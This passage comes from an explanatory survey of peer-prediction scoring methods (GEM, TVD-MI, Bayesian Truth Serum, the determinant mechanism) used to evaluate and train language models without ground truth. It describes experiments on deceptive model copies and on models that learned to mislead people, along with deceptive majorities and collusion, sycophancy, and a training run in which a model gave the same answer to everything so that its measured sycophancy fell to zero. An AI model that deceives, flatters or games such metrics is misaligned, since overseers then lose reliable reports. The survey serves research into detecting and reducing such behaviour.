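Two models almost never write the same paragraph, so nearly every entry in a table of answer counts would be zero or one. The determinant mechanism would need twice as many questions as there are possible texts.

A language model can supply the missing probabilities. If Alice writes x and Bob writes y, Alice's score is

ln P(y | x) − ln P(y)

which is the gain in the log-probability of Bob's answer when the predictor sees Alice's. In the restaurant example, an honest "no" from Alice raises the probability that Bob says "no" from 25% to 40%. She scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 if he does say "no" and −0.22 if he says "yes". Averaged over all pairs of honest answers, the score is 0.0188, their Shannon information. For free text, the model predicts Bob's answer one word fragment at a time, once with Alice's answer in its prompt and once without,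 and multiplies the probabilities.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues call this score GEM and use it to compare models' reviews of research papers with human reviews, which needn't be especially good. They prove that if the number of papers is unlimited and the model's predictions are accurate to within ε, a more informative reviewer's score is at most ε lower than a less informative one's.

In practice, the predictions also reflect writing style, so GEM first has a model rewrite all the reviews in a standard form. A variant includes the paper's abstract in both prompts, so that reviewers get no credit for repeating it. In the 2024 tests, GEM scores didn't rise significantly when the researchers padded or rephrased the reviews.

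### A weak model as the expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the same gain in log-probability to compare and train models. Each round has three roles:

- The source gives the answer that earns the score.
- The target gives the answer to be predicted.
- The expert, a separate and possibly much weaker model, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without the source's.

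The participants take turns as source and target. With n participants and m experts, each question takes n²m rounds. The expert can also earn a logarithmic score for its predictions, but Qiu and colleagues didn't use this reward in their experiments because they treated their weak experts as honest.

Their first theorem assumes that all the models know the same joint distribution of answers. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to answer honestly, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. One question is enough, but the expert needs the same knowledge that the designer had in Miller and colleagues' original scheme.

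The second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that participants and experts are random draws from the same population. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by deviating alone if m and n are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + K/δ)

Here K is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, and L₀ limits how much two models' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts for a question with four options. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, the bound is about 1.6 million. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

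### Detecting and correcting deception

The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. The participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had about a sixtieth as many parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 that covered 85 subjects and had been rewritten to require free-text answers.

Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs without ground-truth answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's verdicts recovered less, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

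In a separate evaluation with a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters generally ranked in order of size. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times.

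Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction tended to work better as this gap widened. They suggest that a strong expert can predict the target's answer without the source, while a weak one relies on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. But the pattern isn't uniform. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions when the participants had 3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter expert did so equally often with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, and a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions with 7-billion-parameter participants.

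Telling correct answers from incorrect ones was harder. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the overall correlation was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but a designer would still need to know that the choice carries over to questions nobody can check.

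### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the probabilities with a yes/no question. They show two responses to a model, called the critic, and ask it whether both came from the same source, such as the same news article. Some pairs do share a source, and others are matched at random. If the critic answers yes for 80% of the same-source pairs and 10% of the random pairs, the score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

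This score, TVD-MI, has the same structure as Correlated Agreement. It can't exceed the total variation between real and mixed pairs (half the sum of |U − V| used earlier), and a perfect critic would reach that limit. With such a critic, two questions would be enough for an exact guarantee against lies based only on a respondent's own signal. A real critic makes mistakes, so the guarantee is approximate.

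Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation partly because measuring Shannon information can require a very large number of questions. They consider methods that assume nothing about the distribution and use only the pattern of repeated responses. With 100 pairs, such a method can certify at most about 13 units of Shannon information, apart from a 5% chance of exceptions on top of its stated error rate. Certifying 100 units would take more than 10²⁰ pairs. Total variation has a maximum of 1, and the corresponding limit at 100 pairs is already almost 1.

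The tests covered ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews, with about 30 response strategies for each. GPT-4o-mini was both critic and judge. It clearly separated faithful responses from manipulated or low-effort ones in all ten collections as a critic, but in only four as a judge without reference texts. In three collections, the judge rated the bad responses higher on average.

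Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: changing the case of letters at regular intervals, adding formatting tags, padding the text, and inserting repeated patterns. The table gives the probability that a faithful response or pair ranks above one involving a problematic response, where 0.50 is chance.

| Alteration | TVD-MI | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
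|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Formatting tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padding | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Repeated patterns | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

TVD-MI scored 0.77 before the alterations. On peer reviews, it scored only 0.54 even without alterations. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test whether respondents could make an answer easier to match by filling it with useless details from the source. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out.

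Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on seven datasets in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. Manipulations raised the scores given by four model judges in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, those given by GEM in seven, and those given by TVD-MI in none. But TVD-MI failed to penalise 15 of 37 deliberate reductions in quality, so it may be robust partly because it is insensitive. A new version that checks one statement at a time missed three of these reductions and resisted every manipulation.

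The judges still agreed most closely with human ratings. On one set of student peer reviews, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, compared with 0.47 for the statement-level score. But the judges overrated plausible text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much higher scores to medical answers that a model had rewritten using only the question.

The same paper calculates how much an imperfect predictor weakens the data processing inequality. If average scores are within ε of the true information for honest answers and for every manipulated answer, no manipulation can gain more than 2ε. But manipulated text may look unlike anything the predictor has seen, so the error on it, and therefore ε, may be large.

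### Rewards against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward to reduce it. For each true/false question, they used 64 answers from the same model as the crowd, each with a forecast of how people would answer. The score rewards answers that are more common than forecast, so the training didn't require knowing the correct answers.

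Before training, SmolLM3-3B changed 23% of its answers on 100 test questions when the user stated an opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on labelled examples instead reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation. Results for four other models were weaker. On the true/false questions, only Phi-3 improved significantly, and only with the prompt used in training.

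Mytsyk and colleagues prove that sycophantic answers score lower than honest ones on average in a sufficiently large group, but they can't say whether a group of 64 is large enough. They also tested Robust BTS, Witkowski and Parkes's small-group version, which makes honesty an equilibrium with as few as three respondents, but it didn't reduce sycophancy. The Peer Truth Serum, whose guarantee is weaker, worked about as well as the original BTS. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that rewarding rarer answers more matters most, although rewarding only the forecasts helped almost as much. They ran each experiment once, so these comparisons are tentative.

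The reward favours answers that match the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A model that reverses every answer would also get the same reward as one that answers honestly. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid that outcome because the model starts out mostly honest, and mixing honest and reversed answers lowers the reward.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use the gain in log-probability differently. Three small models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the previous answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. The models then train on their own answers, with more weight on those that predict the reference less well. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. But the score doesn't reward informative answers, and the answers aren't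 independent, so the usual guarantees don't apply.

### The determinant mechanism for language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, avoid the problem of free text by asking models only whether another model's answer is correct. Three models of about 7 billion parameters each act as reviewers, and the determinant mechanism scores their yes/no verdicts. In theory, the mechanism's exact guarantee carries over to this system with four or more questions, and the experiments used eight.

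| System | Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Approximate | Accurate predictions and unlimited data |
| Qiu and colleagues, shared beliefs | Exact equilibrium from one question | An expert that knows the joint distribution |
| Qiu and colleagues, differing beliefs | Approximate equilibrium | Many participants and experts |
| TVD-MI | Approximate | An accurate critic |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | In the limit of a large group | Forecasts and a shared prior |
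| Robust BTS | Exact equilibrium from one question | Forecasts and a shared prior |
| Determinant mechanism | Exact dominant truthfulness from four yes/no questions | Similar tasks and consistent strategies |

Only the last system has an exact guarantee that holds for a fixed number of questions and requires only the answers, with no prior knowledge of how they are related. But its training procedure updates a reviewer's verdict on each question separately. Chen and colleagues justify assuming that reviewers use the same strategy on every question by saying that reviewers have no task-specific information, although the reviewers read every question and answer. Reviewers that learn a fixed pattern of verdicts can receive higher rewards than honest ones, as in Frongillo's example.

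The proof that training converges also assumes that the expected payment is concave near honesty. But for a consistent yes/no strategy, the expected payment is proportional to the square of the strategy's determinant, which is convex. So even if the payment rule favours honesty, this proof may not show that training will converge to it.

After training, the reviewers' majority vote answered 70.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the alternatives rewarded the reviewers simply for agreeing with one another, so the experiment can't show how much the determinant contributed.

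### Mistakes that models share

Chen and colleagues also assume that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes without communicating.

The mechanism is still dominantly truthful despite this problem, because each model still maximizes its expected payment by reporting truthfully, but the payments are no longer a reliable way to rank models. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and models A and B each judge 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones correctly. Their joint determinant is 0.09 if their errors are independent, but 0.25 if they make exactly the same mistakes. A third model, C, is always right, and its joint determinant with each of them is 0.15. When A and B share their mistakes, their expected payments are each proportional to 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085, while C's is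 proportional to 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, so C ranks last even though it is the only model that is always right.

Measurements suggest that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that this agreement is higher between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

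Choosing models from different developers may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. They found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. If two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

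pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = q = 0.2, this is 4% if errors are independent and 9.8% if ρ is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity and found that pairing different model families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when they read the verdicts another way.

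Agreement between models can still be useful when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. On every benchmark with room for improvement, the jury models' consensus selected answers better than any other method without access to the correct answer. The paper attributes this to errors that were less correlated across models, and also finds that the mistakes the models share set a minimum error rate.

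Qiu and colleagues checked whether their score only measures similarity to an honest majority by repeating the tests with participants from three model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Weak experts still worked well. They also tested a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, with similar results. These experiments address deliberate deception, but not whether honest models that share a mistake would outscore one that is right.

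### Coordination, different tasks and actual training

Deceptive majorities remain a problem. With four Llama participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers generally kept their advantage when two of the four participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception on its own usually lowered its score. Qiu and colleagues' theorems concern such individual changes, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem.

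Copies of one model can also change together without agreeing to, because training alters them all at once. In two of Mytsyk and colleagues' runs, the model began to give the same answer to every question. This made its measured sycophancy fall to zero, and only the drop in accuracy revealed the problem.

Whether tasks must be similar depends on the method. Qiu and colleagues' score and the Bayesian Truth Serum work within one question, so they don't need similar tasks. TVD-MI compares responses across tasks. If those tasks cover different topics, a critic can tell from the topic alone that two responses belong to the same task, so two vague reviews of the same paper could score well.

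The guarantees also assume that models maximise their expected score. A model that has never been trained on the score hasn't been optimised for it, and Qiu and colleagues report as an experimental finding that the score is useful for ranking such models. Their training procedure uses only the best and worst answers to each question. This rewards rank rather than the average score, as a contest between workers does, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Mytsyk and colleagues likewise prove which answers score higher, but not that training will make those answers more common.
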